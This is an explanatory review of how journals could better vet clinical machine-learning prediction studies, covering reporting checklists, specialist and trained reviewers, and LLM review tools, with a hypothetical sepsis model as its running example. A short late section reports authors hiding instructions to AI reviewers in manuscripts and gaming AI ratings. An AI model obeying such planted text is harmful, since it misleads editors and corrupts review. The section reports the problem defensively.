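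The trial was very small, and the result depends partly on how the researchers treated six manuscripts that the journal rejected after review. These had no revised version to score. The researchers counted rejecting a badly reported trial as a success for the journal, so they estimated each paper's final score as eight minus its original score. A rejected paper that had reported only two items was given a six. Without the rejected papers, the difference was 1.75 items. Under the assumptions least favorable to the checker, it was 0.03, but it is very unlikely that every rejected paper in the control group would have reached a full score, as those assumptions require.

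The trial can't show which part of the check made the difference. It could have been the checker's training, the wording of his requests or the fact that they came with the editor's decision. He also worked with a familiar guideline, and Blanco and colleagues warn that authors may find it harder to respond to requests based on a less established one. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, may well be one such guideline.

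The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, or about an hour for each extra item reported (87 ÷ 1.43). At the same pace per item checked, all 52 parts of TRIPOD+AI would take more than nine hours, though the true figure would be lower because some parts, such as the funding statement, take seconds to find. Checking the ten most useful parts would take under two hours, so a journal with 200 prediction studies a year would need about 360 hours of staff time. Rerunning the code for the same papers would take 1,600 hours, and full audits would take 19,000.

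Simply requiring authors to submit a checklist takes fewer resources but seems to achieve little. Blanco and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which asking authors for a checklist did not make papers more complete, and a 2007 trial found no benefit from suggesting that reviewers consult guidelines. Journals also don't always enforce the requirement. BMJ Open made the CONSORT checklist compulsory, but four of the 28 trial reports that its editors sent for review during the study had arrived without one.

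### How complete are recent papers?

Reporting in papers on machine-learning models was badly incomplete before TRIPOD+AI. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues) scored 152 papers from 2018 and 2019 against the original TRIPOD. The median paper fully reported 38.7% of the items that applied to it. About 70% of the papers gave an AUC or a similar measure, but only 12.5% reported calibration. Five reported following TRIPOD.

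In these scores, an item counts only if a paper includes every part of it, so authors who explain how they filled in missing values but don't name the software get no credit for that item. A score of 38.7% therefore doesn't mean that 61.3% of the information was missing.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of AI models for sepsis in intensive care, extracted an AUC or equivalent from 64 of 75 studies, but only 38 reported calibration. The studies did not consistently describe when they measured the predictors, how they handled missing data or whether their code was available. Reporting of calibration may have improved since 2019, although the two reviews cover different kinds of paper.

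Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found that machine-learning papers reported 28.4% of TRIPOD+AI items, while papers using conventional statistics reported 38.1% of the original TRIPOD items. Authors rarely used the guideline available at the time. Only 16 of the 53 studies claimed to follow TRIPOD, and seven supplied a completed checklist. The difference in scores is weak evidence that machine-learning authors are more careless, because their papers were judged against a longer and newer list. The low machine-learning score also doesn't show that TRIPOD+AI has failed, because nearly all the studies date from 2020 and 2021, before it was published.

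A before-and-after comparison is a better test of the new guideline, TRIPOD+AI. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* checked abstracts of papers on AI models in orthopaedic surgery for improvement in the 18 months after the guideline appeared. According to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, no abstract met all four criteria tested. Fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval for the model's performance, and that share did not rise. However, researchers may have written many of the later papers before they had heard of the guideline. Abstracts also leave out details that the full papers may include.

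Some reviews report much higher scores. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, 28 studies of cancer patients met an average of 60% of the TRIPOD+AI checklist, more than twice the COVID-19 figure. Differences in scoring could explain part of this gap. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system, which should make later reviews easier to compare.

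An average score can also obscure which sections are poorly reported. *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, a review of 325 imaging studies, found 98% adherence to CLAIM for titles and abstracts. For methods, which a reviewer most needs when looking for leakage, the average was 19.8 points out of 38, or 52%. Scores rose over the years.

### Too many boxes to tick?

One complaint is that there are too many checklists. Researchers have written hundreds since the first version of CONSORT in 1996. Collins and colleagues list eight for AI studies in health alone, including two that were still in preparation in 2024. An author who has to complete three overlapping forms may do all of them badly, and a reviewer with four hours for the whole paper is unlikely to check any of them line by line.

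Another complaint, for which there is some evidence, is that authors learn to tick boxes without doing better research. The studies in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of models that detect an infection around dental implants, met an average of 73.3% of CLAIM items. None of them had tested its model on outside data, registered the study or made a protocol available. An editor who saw only the average score might think the models were ready for use.

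Kwong, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in *Predicting non-muscle invasive bladder cancer outcomes using artificial intelligence* when they applied APPRAISE-AI, which they had developed, to 15 studies. Reporting quality was one of the two strongest areas, while methods, robustness and reproducibility were the weakest. The median total was 37 out of 100, which counts as low quality. Kwong and colleagues suggest that medical authors are used to describing their patients and limitations, which journals often require, but are less familiar with details such as hyperparameter tuning. On this view, authors do respond to requirements, but the old requirements covered the wrong things for a machine-learning paper.

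Some journal editors also fear that reviewers who have to check reporting will comment less on whether a study is important or new. Neither reminder trial measured this. The risk disappears if a staff member does the checking, as at BMJ Open.

The best argument for checklists is that omissions are much easier to spot than errors. Only a specialist can judge whether a team handled its missing data well, but anyone can see that a paper doesn't mention missing data. The Kaggle stroke and diabetes tables, which met none of nine provenance items, would have failed a check by someone with no training in statistics. Editors can also enforce a checklist easily by returning manuscripts that leave items out.

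Journals would get most of this benefit from a short checklist. For a prediction model, the checklist could cover where and when the data were collected, how many patients and outcomes were in each part of the analysis, when each predictor was measured, how the team divided the data, whether it checked calibration and who can get the code. A team that follows TRIPOD+AI should have these answers ready. PROBAST+AI requires more judgement, so it better suits the statistician or machine-learning researcher on the panel.

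A trained member of the journal's staff could do this check, ideally before the paper goes to reviewers. At BMJ Open, the authors received the checker's requests together with the reviews, so the reviewers had already judged the incomplete version. Blanco and colleagues considered an earlier check but didn't want to disrupt the journal's routine. They expected an earlier check to take the same effort as a later one and to make the reviewers' work easier. With an earlier check, reviewers of the sepsis paper would know from the start that the 40,000 admissions came from 31,000 patients.

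## Do specialist reviewers and reviewer training help?

A staff member with a checklist can get the sepsis team to report how many patients it had, but someone else has to realise that repeat admissions could have inflated the AUC. An editor can invite a specialist who would spot such problems, or try to teach the journal's existing reviewers to do so.

### What each specialist notices

Kwong and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of early bladder cancer whose faults would have taken at least three kinds of reviewer to catch. The studies predicted whether a tumour would come back or progress, and they used seven different definitions of each outcome. Some counted a tumour as having progressed when it grew from the bladder's lining into the layer beneath. Others counted only growth into the muscle, after which surgeons often have to remove the bladder. Both outcomes are recorded as a column of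 zeros and ones, so an engineer could miss the difference, but a urologist would ask which one a model predicts because they lead to different treatment.

A statistician would have looked at the sample sizes. The median study had 125 patients, and cancer progressed in a median of 19% of patients, so a typical study might have had about 24 cases of progression. A model with ten predictors would then have about 2.4 cases per predictor, while an old rule of thumb for regression is ten. None of the 15 studies reported a sample-size calculation, and only three included a calibration plot. One study reported 100% accuracy on a test set of 11 patients, but even when a model gets all 11 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends down to about 72%.

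Three of the studies trained and tested their models on the same patients. A machine-learning engineer would reject that immediately, but a clinician used to other kinds of research might not find it odd.

The sepsis paper could go wrong in the same three ways. Suppose the team had no reliable diagnoses, so it counted an admission as sepsis if doctors took blood cultures and gave at least four days of antibiotics. This definition is easy to program, but it makes treatment part of the outcome. A patient whose sepsis the doctors missed would be counted as not having it, and a model with antibiotic orders among its inputs would partly be using those orders to predict antibiotic treatment. The physician could spot this from one sentence in the methods.

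She would be less likely to notice what oversampling does to the predicted risks. If the team copied sepsis cases until they made up half of the training set, the odds of sepsis in that set would be 19 times higher than on the ward. A patient with a true risk of 5% could then get a prediction of 50%. The AUC might barely change, and the team would have split its data correctly. A statistician would expect the problem and ask for the calibration plot. If the journal had obtained the code, the engineer would find the line that splits the data by admission number.

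Many published papers don't seem to have had such a reader, or their authors ignored the advice. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies*, found calibration measures missing in 494 of 522 instances. More recently, *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* appraised ten studies of models for diagnosing or managing appendicitis in children. Three studies reported some measure of calibration, and three reported an external validation. None of the ten assessed whether using the model would do patients more good than harm at a given alarm threshold.

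### How many journals use statistical reviewers?

Some medical journals have used statistical reviewers since at least the 1970s, so more evidence exists about them than about machine-learning reviewers. *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (Hardwicke and Goodman, 2020) surveyed 364 leading journals in 2017 and got usable answers from 107.

| Share of research articles that got a statistical review | Journals |
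|---|---|
| 10% or less ("rarely or never") | 36 (34%) |
| 10–50% | 36 (34%) |
| 50–99% | 10 (9%) |
| All | 25 (23%) |

In a similar survey from 1998, 33% of 114 journals reviewed the statistics of every research article. The drop to 23% could be chance, but there is no sign that statistical review became more common over those two decades, even though researchers became much more worried about false findings. The true figures for medical journals as a whole are probably lower, because Hardwicke and Goodman approached the journals with the highest impact factors, and those that care about statistics may have been more likely to respond. Hardwicke and Goodman cite a survey of 30 dermatology editors, 24 of whom rarely used statistical review.

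Of the 36 journals in the bottom group, 14 told the researchers that their articles didn't need specialist statistical review, nine lacked the money or the statisticians, and eight thought their ordinary reviewers and editors already covered the statistics. Those eight may be too optimistic, since only 38.5% of the BMC reviewer reports on cancer models evaluated the statistical methods.

Editors who use statistical review think highly of it. At the 71 journals that used it for more than a tenth of their articles, 73% of editors said that it led to an important change at least half of the time. Most also valued it for non-statistical matters, such as whether the conclusions fit the evidence. About half reported that it delayed decisions by less than a week or not at all. These editors had already chosen to pay for or organise such reviews, so their estimates are probably too favourable.

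A more recent survey by Michal Ordak of the Medical University of Warsaw covered 141 editors. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Data verification*, 48.9% said their journal had a statistical editor, and 54.6% said a statistics expert took part in peer review. Most estimated that only 1% to 10% of submitted manuscripts got a statistical review. The two surveys can't establish a trend, because Ordak asked about submitted manuscripts, while Hardwicke and Goodman asked about published articles at leading journals.

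Journals can limit statisticians' work by choosing when to involve them. *Authors' Assessment of the Impact and Value of Statistical Review*, by Stack, Ludwig and colleagues, describes a general medical journal whose statistical editors review every provisionally accepted paper. The median journal in the 2017 survey accepted 18% of submissions, so waiting until that stage spares the statistician most papers. But clinical reviewers may have spent hours on a study that the journal then rejects on statistical grounds.

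Dedicated machine-learning reviewers are easiest to find at journals devoted to the subject, such as *JMIR AI* and *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023) announced another, a monthly journal for research on AI in medicine from NEJM Group, which publishes the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among general journals, the Lancet Group has required a data-science expert to review papers with very large datasets since 2020. Kwong and colleagues want editorial boards to recruit reviewers with AI expertise just as they recruit statistical reviewers. If journals used AI reviewers only as often as they used statistical reviewers in the 2017 figures, most papers would not get one.

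### What happened when a journal added a statistician?

The best evidence that specialist review improves papers comes from a randomised trial at Medicina Clínica, a Spanish weekly journal. In *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 129 manuscripts to four groups. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. The first group got no additional review, the second also got a statistical reviewer, the third had its clinical reviewers sent a letter suggesting reporting checklists, and the fourth got both the statistical reviewer and the letter.

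Two evaluators, one of them Cobo, scored each paper before and after review without knowing its group. They used a modified version of a scale by Goodman and colleagues, which has 36 items such as the study design, the description of the sample and the tone of the conclusions. They scored each item from 1 to 5, so the total could range from 36 to 180. The 115 papers that completed the trial averaged 84.5 before review.

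The two groups with a statistician improved by 9.1 and 11.3 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for the two without. Cobo and his co-authors estimated the effect of adding a statistician at 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.7). That interval looks too narrow. The improvements had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, which for groups of this size would give an interval of about 3.2 to 7.8, still well above zero. Suggesting a checklist added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant and fits the poor results of the later reminder trials.

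An effect of 5.5 points is equivalent to raising five or six of the 36 items by one grade each. It more than doubled the improvement from ordinary review, but the average paper still scored roughly 95 out of 180. The largest gains were in the description of quantitative methods, the clarity of the results and the study design.

The trial can't separate the effect of adding a statistician from the effect of adding a third reader, because the papers with a statistician had three reviewers and the others had two. The gains in methods and design suggest that expertise mattered. But organisation and style also improved, and any attentive third reader might have helped with those. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined this trial with an earlier, smaller one and found an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98), but the same team ran both trials at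 the same journal.

There are reasons to expect a similar benefit for machine-learning papers. Most of the 115 papers were observational studies, as the sepsis paper is, and only three reported randomised trials. Of the 39 statistical reviewers, only 16 had a degree in statistics and 13 had one in medicine, so a journal may not need a professor of machine learning to get some of the benefit.

The scale, however, measures manuscript quality, and none of its items concerns how a team separated its training and test patients. A study with leakage could therefore score well if its authors described it clearly. Adding a confidence interval at a statistician's request takes authors an afternoon, but if the engineer finds that the sepsis team split its data by admission, the team has to rerun the study, and its main result may disappear. The trial does not show how often authors agree to requests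 like the engineer's, or how often editors insist on them.

Editors don't always insist even on smaller corrections. Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study in which Schriger and colleagues found that a leading emergency medicine journal had published many errors its statistical reviewers had flagged. Some authors ignored the comments or falsely said they had fixed the problems. Others never received the comments, or disputed them and no editor followed up. The journal then changed its procedures. In the 2017 survey, the statistician always or usually saw the revised paper at 72% of the journals that used statistical review. This second look should catch false claims that problems were fixed.

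### Can journals train the reviewers they have?

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* summarises ten randomised trials published up to April 2022, with 722 reviewers in seven of them and 491 manuscripts in the other three. The training included workshops, mentoring, a video course and written feedback. The review rates the certainty of each finding using GRADE, a standard system in which "low" means the true effect could differ substantially from the estimate.

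| Intervention | What the trials measured | Effect (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails about checklist items | Share of items adequately reported | 2 percentage points more (−2 to 6) | Moderate |
| Training | Errors found, out of nine | 0.55 more (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Training | Ratings of review quality | Little or none, in six trials | Low |
| Feedback on scoring | Agreement between grant reviewers | Little or none, in one trial | Low |
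| Video course | Agreement between grant reviewers | Little or none, in one trial | Very low |

Cochrane's finding on errors comes from a single trial of 418 reviewers, and its figures match those for the third paper in The BMJ's experiment with planted errors. Schroter and colleagues found no significant difference on that paper, but Cochrane seems to have combined the two trained groups, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

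The only finding with moderate certainty is that reminder emails do little. The other findings come mostly from small trials that left out important information, so good training could still have a useful effect. The BMJ's reviewers were also learning to look for faults in randomised trials, a design that most of them already knew. A physician who has never heard of data leakage might gain more from an hour's teaching, because she would learn to ask new questions, such as whether any patient appears in both the training and test sets. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

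Training may work better when the task is narrow. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports that early-career researchers who had learned to use COBPeer, an online tool based on the CONSORT guideline, identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. They were looking for missing information, which is easier than judging an analysis. A journal could still use such reviewers for a first check and leave the rest to its senior reviewers.

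Early-career researchers may also be the ones who know the newer methods. Spanish universities began offering statistics degrees only in the 1990s, and the reviewers in Cobo's trial who held one were 33 on average, much younger than those who had come to statistics from medicine or biology. An editor who looks for machine-learning reviewers only among senior professors could worsen a similar shortage of qualified reviewers.

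### Five questions for a first look

A reader who can't assess a model in depth may still be able to tell whether it deserves a closer look. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions for this first appraisal, for use on models in papers published by or submitted to medical journals. The questions are meant to address three obstacles that keep models out of clinical care: incomplete reporting, poor performance outside the population used for development, and a lack of usable software. The third rarely comes up in peer review. If the sepsis team publishes an AUC but no program or formula, other hospitals can't use or test the model.

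*Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI*, published the same year, also recommends a short list of five questions to reviewers of cancer models, and the questions apply just as well to sepsis models.

| Question | Answer for the sepsis paper | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the study clearly reported? | No, the first version gives admissions but not patients | Anyone with a checklist |
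| Is the design at low risk of bias? | No, because of the split and the antibiotic orders | A specialist, or two |
| Does the endpoint match the clinical claim? | Unclear | A physician |
| Did the team test the model in conditions like real use? | No, only on stored records | A physician |
| Is there evidence beyond retrospective internal validation? | No, all the patients came from one hospital | Anyone |

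The third answer is unclear because the team claims that its model gives early warning. The model uses data from a patient's first day to predict sepsis over the next two days. If some of the 2,000 patients with sepsis were already septic when they arrived, the model is partly detecting sepsis that the ward already knew about. A physician could ask how many such patients there were and what the AUC is without them.

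Stored records also differ from a working ward in ways that a physician would know. For example, a nurse might take blood at 11 p.m. on the first day, and the laboratory might report the result at 2 a.m. If the database files the result under the time of the sample, the model can use it three hours before any doctor could.

A non-specialist who doesn't know what a hyperparameter is could work through the list in perhaps twenty minutes and would then have good grounds for action. An editor could return the paper for the missing number of patients before sending it to reviewers. A physician on the panel could insist that the authors remove any suggestion that hospitals should use the model now. A doctor reading the published paper could decide to wait until the model has been tested at a second hospital.

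A non-specialist is most likely to get the second question wrong, and it covers the sepsis paper's most serious faults. Someone who doesn't know about leakage may read "we randomly split the dataset" and answer that the risk of bias is low. It would be safer to allow "I can't tell" as an answer and treat it as a reason to invite a specialist. The questions would then help an editor decide which papers to send to the few specialists available, but a paper that passes all of them could still contain the lactate values from after the first day.

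### Scarcity, pay and rivals

Pesquisa FAPESP reports that 89.6% of the journals in Ordak's survey that carried out statistical reviews had difficulty recruiting people with the right experience. The editors in the 2017 survey were much less worried about this, probably because they worked for prestigious journals and many had statisticians on their boards. Machine-learning reviewers may be even harder to find. Even the editor-in-chief of NEJM AI has spoken of problems recruiting high-calibre reviewers, according to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*.

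Pay matters more for specialist reviewers, such as statisticians, than for other reviewers. A cardiologist who reviews a cardiology paper learns something about her own field and may expect the same favour in return. A statistician gets neither benefit, which is why, Hardwicke and Goodman argue, journals often have to pay. Of the journals in their survey that used statistical review regularly, 55% paid the reviewers, compared with about a third in 1998. Engineers have the same reasons to decline, and technology companies will pay far more for their time than journals will.

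A central pool of vetted methods reviewers could spread the cost. Hardwicke and Goodman suggest funding it through a standard fee in research grants or through subscriptions from journals and publishers. Each review would stay with the manuscript when it moved to another journal. At present, if one journal's statistician finds the fault in the sepsis paper and the editor rejects it, the team can send the same version to another journal, which may have no statistician.

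In a small field, the people best able to judge a model may be building a rival one. An engineer who develops sepsis alarms for a company could delay a competing paper, or learn from it before publication. Journals ask reviewers to declare such interests, but an editor who excludes everyone who declares one may have nobody left. The editor can avoid much of this problem by choosing a physician who knows about sepsis and an engineer who works on something else. An engineer who works on eye scans has no stake in which sepsis model succeeds, and can still check whether a team split its data by patient.

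Hardwicke and Goodman warn, however, that reviewers from an external pool can lack knowledge of the subject or have idiosyncratic preferences, and that an editor without a statistician on the staff can't tell whether their demands are reasonable. An engineer, for example, might insist on a neural network where logistic regression would do. Hardwicke and Goodman favour putting methodologists on the editorial board, where they can settle such disputes and teach the other editors over time. A board member could also pass questions between reviewers. To expose the antibiotic orders in the sepsis paper, the engineer could list the model's inputs, and the board member could ask the physician which of them a doctor would order only after suspecting sepsis.

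Specialist reviewers can't use their expertise much if they don't receive the study's files. An engineer who has only the manuscript can ask how the team split its data but can't verify the answer. With the code, the engineer can check the split in about half an hour. At a journal with 200 prediction studies a year, checking every paper would take a specialist about 100 hours, which one part-time editor could manage.

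## Can AI tools do the checking?

If there are too few specialists to check every model, journals could give some of the work to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM could compare a manuscript with a reporting guideline or look for methodological errors in the text. It could also inspect the code if the team shares it, and rerun the analysis if the team shares the data too.

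### Checking a manuscript against a guideline

An editor could give an LLM the sepsis manuscript and a list of TRIPOD+AI items, and ask it to quote the passage that meets each item or report that there is none. A staff member could then check each quotation in seconds. The LLM would find the number of admissions (40,000) but not the number of patients, and the editor could ask the team for it before inviting reviewers. The trained checker at BMJ Open needed well over an hour per manuscript, so even a rough first pass could save a journal a lot of work.

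AI tools can probably check some items better than others. A forum post, HIFA's *Peer reviewers using AI to conduct instant 'peer review'* (2026), quotes a study by Lettner and colleagues, who concluded that AI can reliably support the objective parts of risk-of-bias assessment but is limited where the answer depends on interpretation or context. For example, judging whether patients were excluded for good reasons takes more interpretation than checking whether a paper gives the number of patients. LLMs may therefore be more dependable with TRIPOD+AI than with PROBAST+AI, which requires more judgement.

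### Finding errors in the text

At one cardiology journal, AI reviews agreed with the editors' decisions about as often as human reviews did. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) used LLMs (Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini) to generate a review of each of 20 accepted and 20 rejected manuscripts. The AI recommendation matched the editors' decision for 27 of the 40 papers (67.5%). The human reviewers' majority recommendation matched it for 23 of the 32 papers without a tied vote (71.9%). Two editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-generated scored the quality of the AI reviews at an average of 13.2 out of 14, compared with 11.4 for the human reviews.

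However, nobody counted the errors that each review found. The editors presumably had the human reviews when they made their decisions, which would have built in some agreement between the two. The LLMs ran in "deep research" mode, which can search the web, and all 40 papers, including the rejected ones, were eventually published. If a paper was already online, the LLM could have found it, which would be data leakage. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, blocked publishers' websites to prevent this, but Zancanaro and colleagues don't mention doing so.

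Planting errors in papers is a more direct test. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including clinical ones. Of four current LLMs, the weakest caught 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest 60.5%. The BMJ's reviewers found 29% of major errors, but in different papers with nine such errors each, so the figures don't show whether people or LLMs are better at finding errors.

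Hamroun also had the LLMs review the articles without the planted flaws, and they recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews. Some of the articles may have deserved it, since top journals do publish flawed work. But one LLM gave this verdict on every article, which doesn't help an editor choose between papers. In an ophthalmology study of 300 manuscripts, *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, the LLMs were far more lenient than human reviewers. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected 2% of the manuscripts each, while human reviewers rejected 73%. An editor would do better to ignore an LLM's verdict and read its reasons.

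AI reviewers' criticisms are often good. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 14 of them in the health sciences. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with 7.7% of the best human's. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews contained an average of 8.8. This limit may have raised the AI reviewers' scores by letting them leave out their weakest criticisms, though Kim and colleagues call it a stricter test for the AI.

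About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct, so an AI reviewer can catch problems that a human panel misses. Adding a second AI reviewer would help less, because criticisms from different LLMs overlapped far more than criticisms from different people did (21% against 3%). This overlap suggests that the LLMs may also miss the same problems.

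*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, a newer LLM, with paid experts who had reviewed 124 papers for a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on their drafts. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Another LLM, GPT-5.5, preferred them on every criterion, though an AI judge might favour AI writing. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases. The service began at a social science institute, so the result may not carry over to clinical prediction models.

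### How much depends on the prompt?

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 machine-learning papers and 15 astrophysics papers. The errors included wrong percentages, faulty equations, misquoted sources and contradictions between the methods and the results. The researchers tested three LLMs with two prompts each, one a single sentence asking for a referee report and the other 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of errors found in the machine-learning papers.

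| AI reviewer | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools for running code | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |

A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for a review is using something close to the one-sentence prompt. A journal that writes its own instructions could get much more from the same LLM. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may do better with either prompt.

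These scores don't show how often an LLM would catch data leakage. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors with a clear location in the text and didn't test for missing controls or inadequate experiments. If the sepsis paper says only that the team "randomly split the dataset", it contains no contradiction for an LLM to find.

There is some evidence that LLMs can spot possible leakage from a description of a study. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) tested several LLMs on a published paper about recognising hand gestures for drone rescues, and they independently identified leakage. The test used only one paper, and it was outside medicine. The result would also be stronger evidence if the same LLMs had correctly found no leakage in a similar paper with a sound split between training and test data, because an LLM that always reports leakage will be right about every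 paper that has it.

An LLM has one advantage over the sepsis panel, whose members each know only part of what is needed to spot the problem with the antibiotic orders. Its training data covers both medicine and machine learning, so it could recognise the problem from the list of predictors alone.

### False alarms and empty criticism

With the detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 made 69 criticisms of the 15 machine-learning papers before anyone had planted errors in them. Zubeldia and colleagues, whose checks also relied on LLMs, judged nine of these clearly false, or 0.6 per paper. The rate was almost the same in the study of *Nature*-family papers, where an average AI review made 4.2 criticisms and 13.8% of GPT-5.2's were wrong or unclear. At that rate, a journal with 200 prediction studies a year would get about 120 false alarms, which would take staff 30 hours to dismiss if each took 15 minutes.

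Some false alarms take more expertise to dismiss. In the machine-learning papers, 67% of the stronger AI reviewers' complaints about mathematics were false. An editor without a mathematician to ask might send the false complaints to the authors, who would have to spend time refuting them.

Criticism can also be correct but of little use. An LLM might tell the sepsis team to test its model at more hospitals, discuss missing data in more depth and soften its conclusions. This is fair advice for almost any single-hospital study, but an editor could mistake it for the result of a careful reading. Kim and colleagues found 16 recurring weaknesses in AI reviews, including exaggerating minor problems and not knowing the conventions of a subfield. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement and awareness of context. An editor could filter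 out some of the generic criticism by requiring each point to include the relevant passage from the paper and a check that would show whether it is right.

LLMs may also be biased against some useful papers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) suggests that they tend to give lower scores to papers whose main contribution is to expose failures, risks or limitations. A study showing that the sepsis model fails at a second hospital would be that kind of paper.

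### Reading the code

Kim and colleagues let their AI reviewers open the code for the papers they reviewed, which was available for 74% of them. In one example, the AI traced a simulation method to the line of code that does its central calculation. It found no safeguard against a type of input that makes the calculation unstable, built a small example of that input and showed that the program crashed on it. Finding the line that splits the sepsis data should be easier.

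The difficulty grows with the amount of code. One of the AI reviewers' main weaknesses was losing track of material spread over many files. The median paper had 18 code files, but one had 8,285. Judging code is also harder than searching it. When Sounack and colleagues checked GPT-5.2's grading of 35 repositories, the model was always right about whether a repository contained tests, but less accurate about whether the documentation was adequate.

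For the sepsis paper, an LLM could report that the team split its data by admission number and that the query for the highest lactate covers the whole stay. A reviewer could confirm both by reading a few lines of code.

### Rerunning the analysis

An agent is an LLM that can run programs and decide what to do next from the results. A journal could put one in an isolated environment with the sepsis team's files and tell it to install the software, run the code and compare the AUC with the published 0.88. The agent would then make the changes that expose leakage, such as splitting the data by patient, and run the code again.

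An agent could probably fix many of the missing packages and wrong file paths that stop shared code from running. But it should record every change it makes. If it gets the team's 0.88 only after rewriting part of the code, it hasn't reproduced their result.

The journal should also specify the checks, because an agent may not run any on its own. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, the version of Claude with tools only read the paper and replied when it got the one-sentence prompt. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs on the astrophysics papers, and the share of numerical errors it found there rose from 42% to 91%. It never downloaded the cited papers, though it could have. The agents had the manuscripts but not the authors' data, so the study tested checks of calculations in the text, not full reruns.

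In *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, Kelkar (2026) describes a dispute in economics over an AI rerun. An anonymous author had two agents, one based on Claude and the other on ChatGPT, repeat analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and had a third agent check the results. The author published a list of problems, and Zucman called its promotion a hit job. The list came without the data or code behind it, so nobody could check the agents' work.

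A medical journal could avoid this by publishing the agent's programs with its findings. The sepsis team could then run the same checks themselves, and it wouldn't matter whether a person or an LLM had written them.

### Can authors fool the tools?

In July 2026, Science News reported that AI tools meant to vet research are easy to fool (Ananya 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*). Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher of *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* has retracted a paper that contained such an instruction. New guidelines in South Korea ban hidden instructions and restrict the use of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026).

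*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) found that authors can also raise an AI reviewer's rating without changing the science. This is another reason for editors not to rely on ratings. A specific test is harder to manipulate, because nothing the sepsis team writes in its manuscript can change how many patients appear in both sets. The team could still tamper with the records before sharing them.

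### Who may see the manuscript?

A manuscript under review is confidential. If a reviewer pastes it into a public chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot receives the text and, depending on its terms, may store it or use it for training. The ICMJE therefore warns reviewers that confidentiality may rule out uploading a manuscript to AI software, and expects them to tell the journal if they use AI. However, HIFA's post describes increasing reports of reviewers who submit an AI review as their own expert opinion.

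Journals can reduce the risk by providing the tool themselves. *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* describes a BMJ pilot in which Alahdab, Franco and colleagues ran five LLMs in a private workspace and kept the AI reviews out of the editors' decisions. Early results favoured the AI reviews on some measures of quality, but they cover only five submissions, and the LLMs are now old. NEJM AI, by contrast, uses AI in its decisions on selected papers. Scalene (2025), a newsletter about peer review, reports that the journal combines human and AI review to assess these papers within seven days and has published its prompts and the LLMs' responses.

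In *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, a survey of medical journal reviewers, 38% agreed that chatbots could help find errors in a manuscript's data or methods, 24% disagreed and the rest were unsure.

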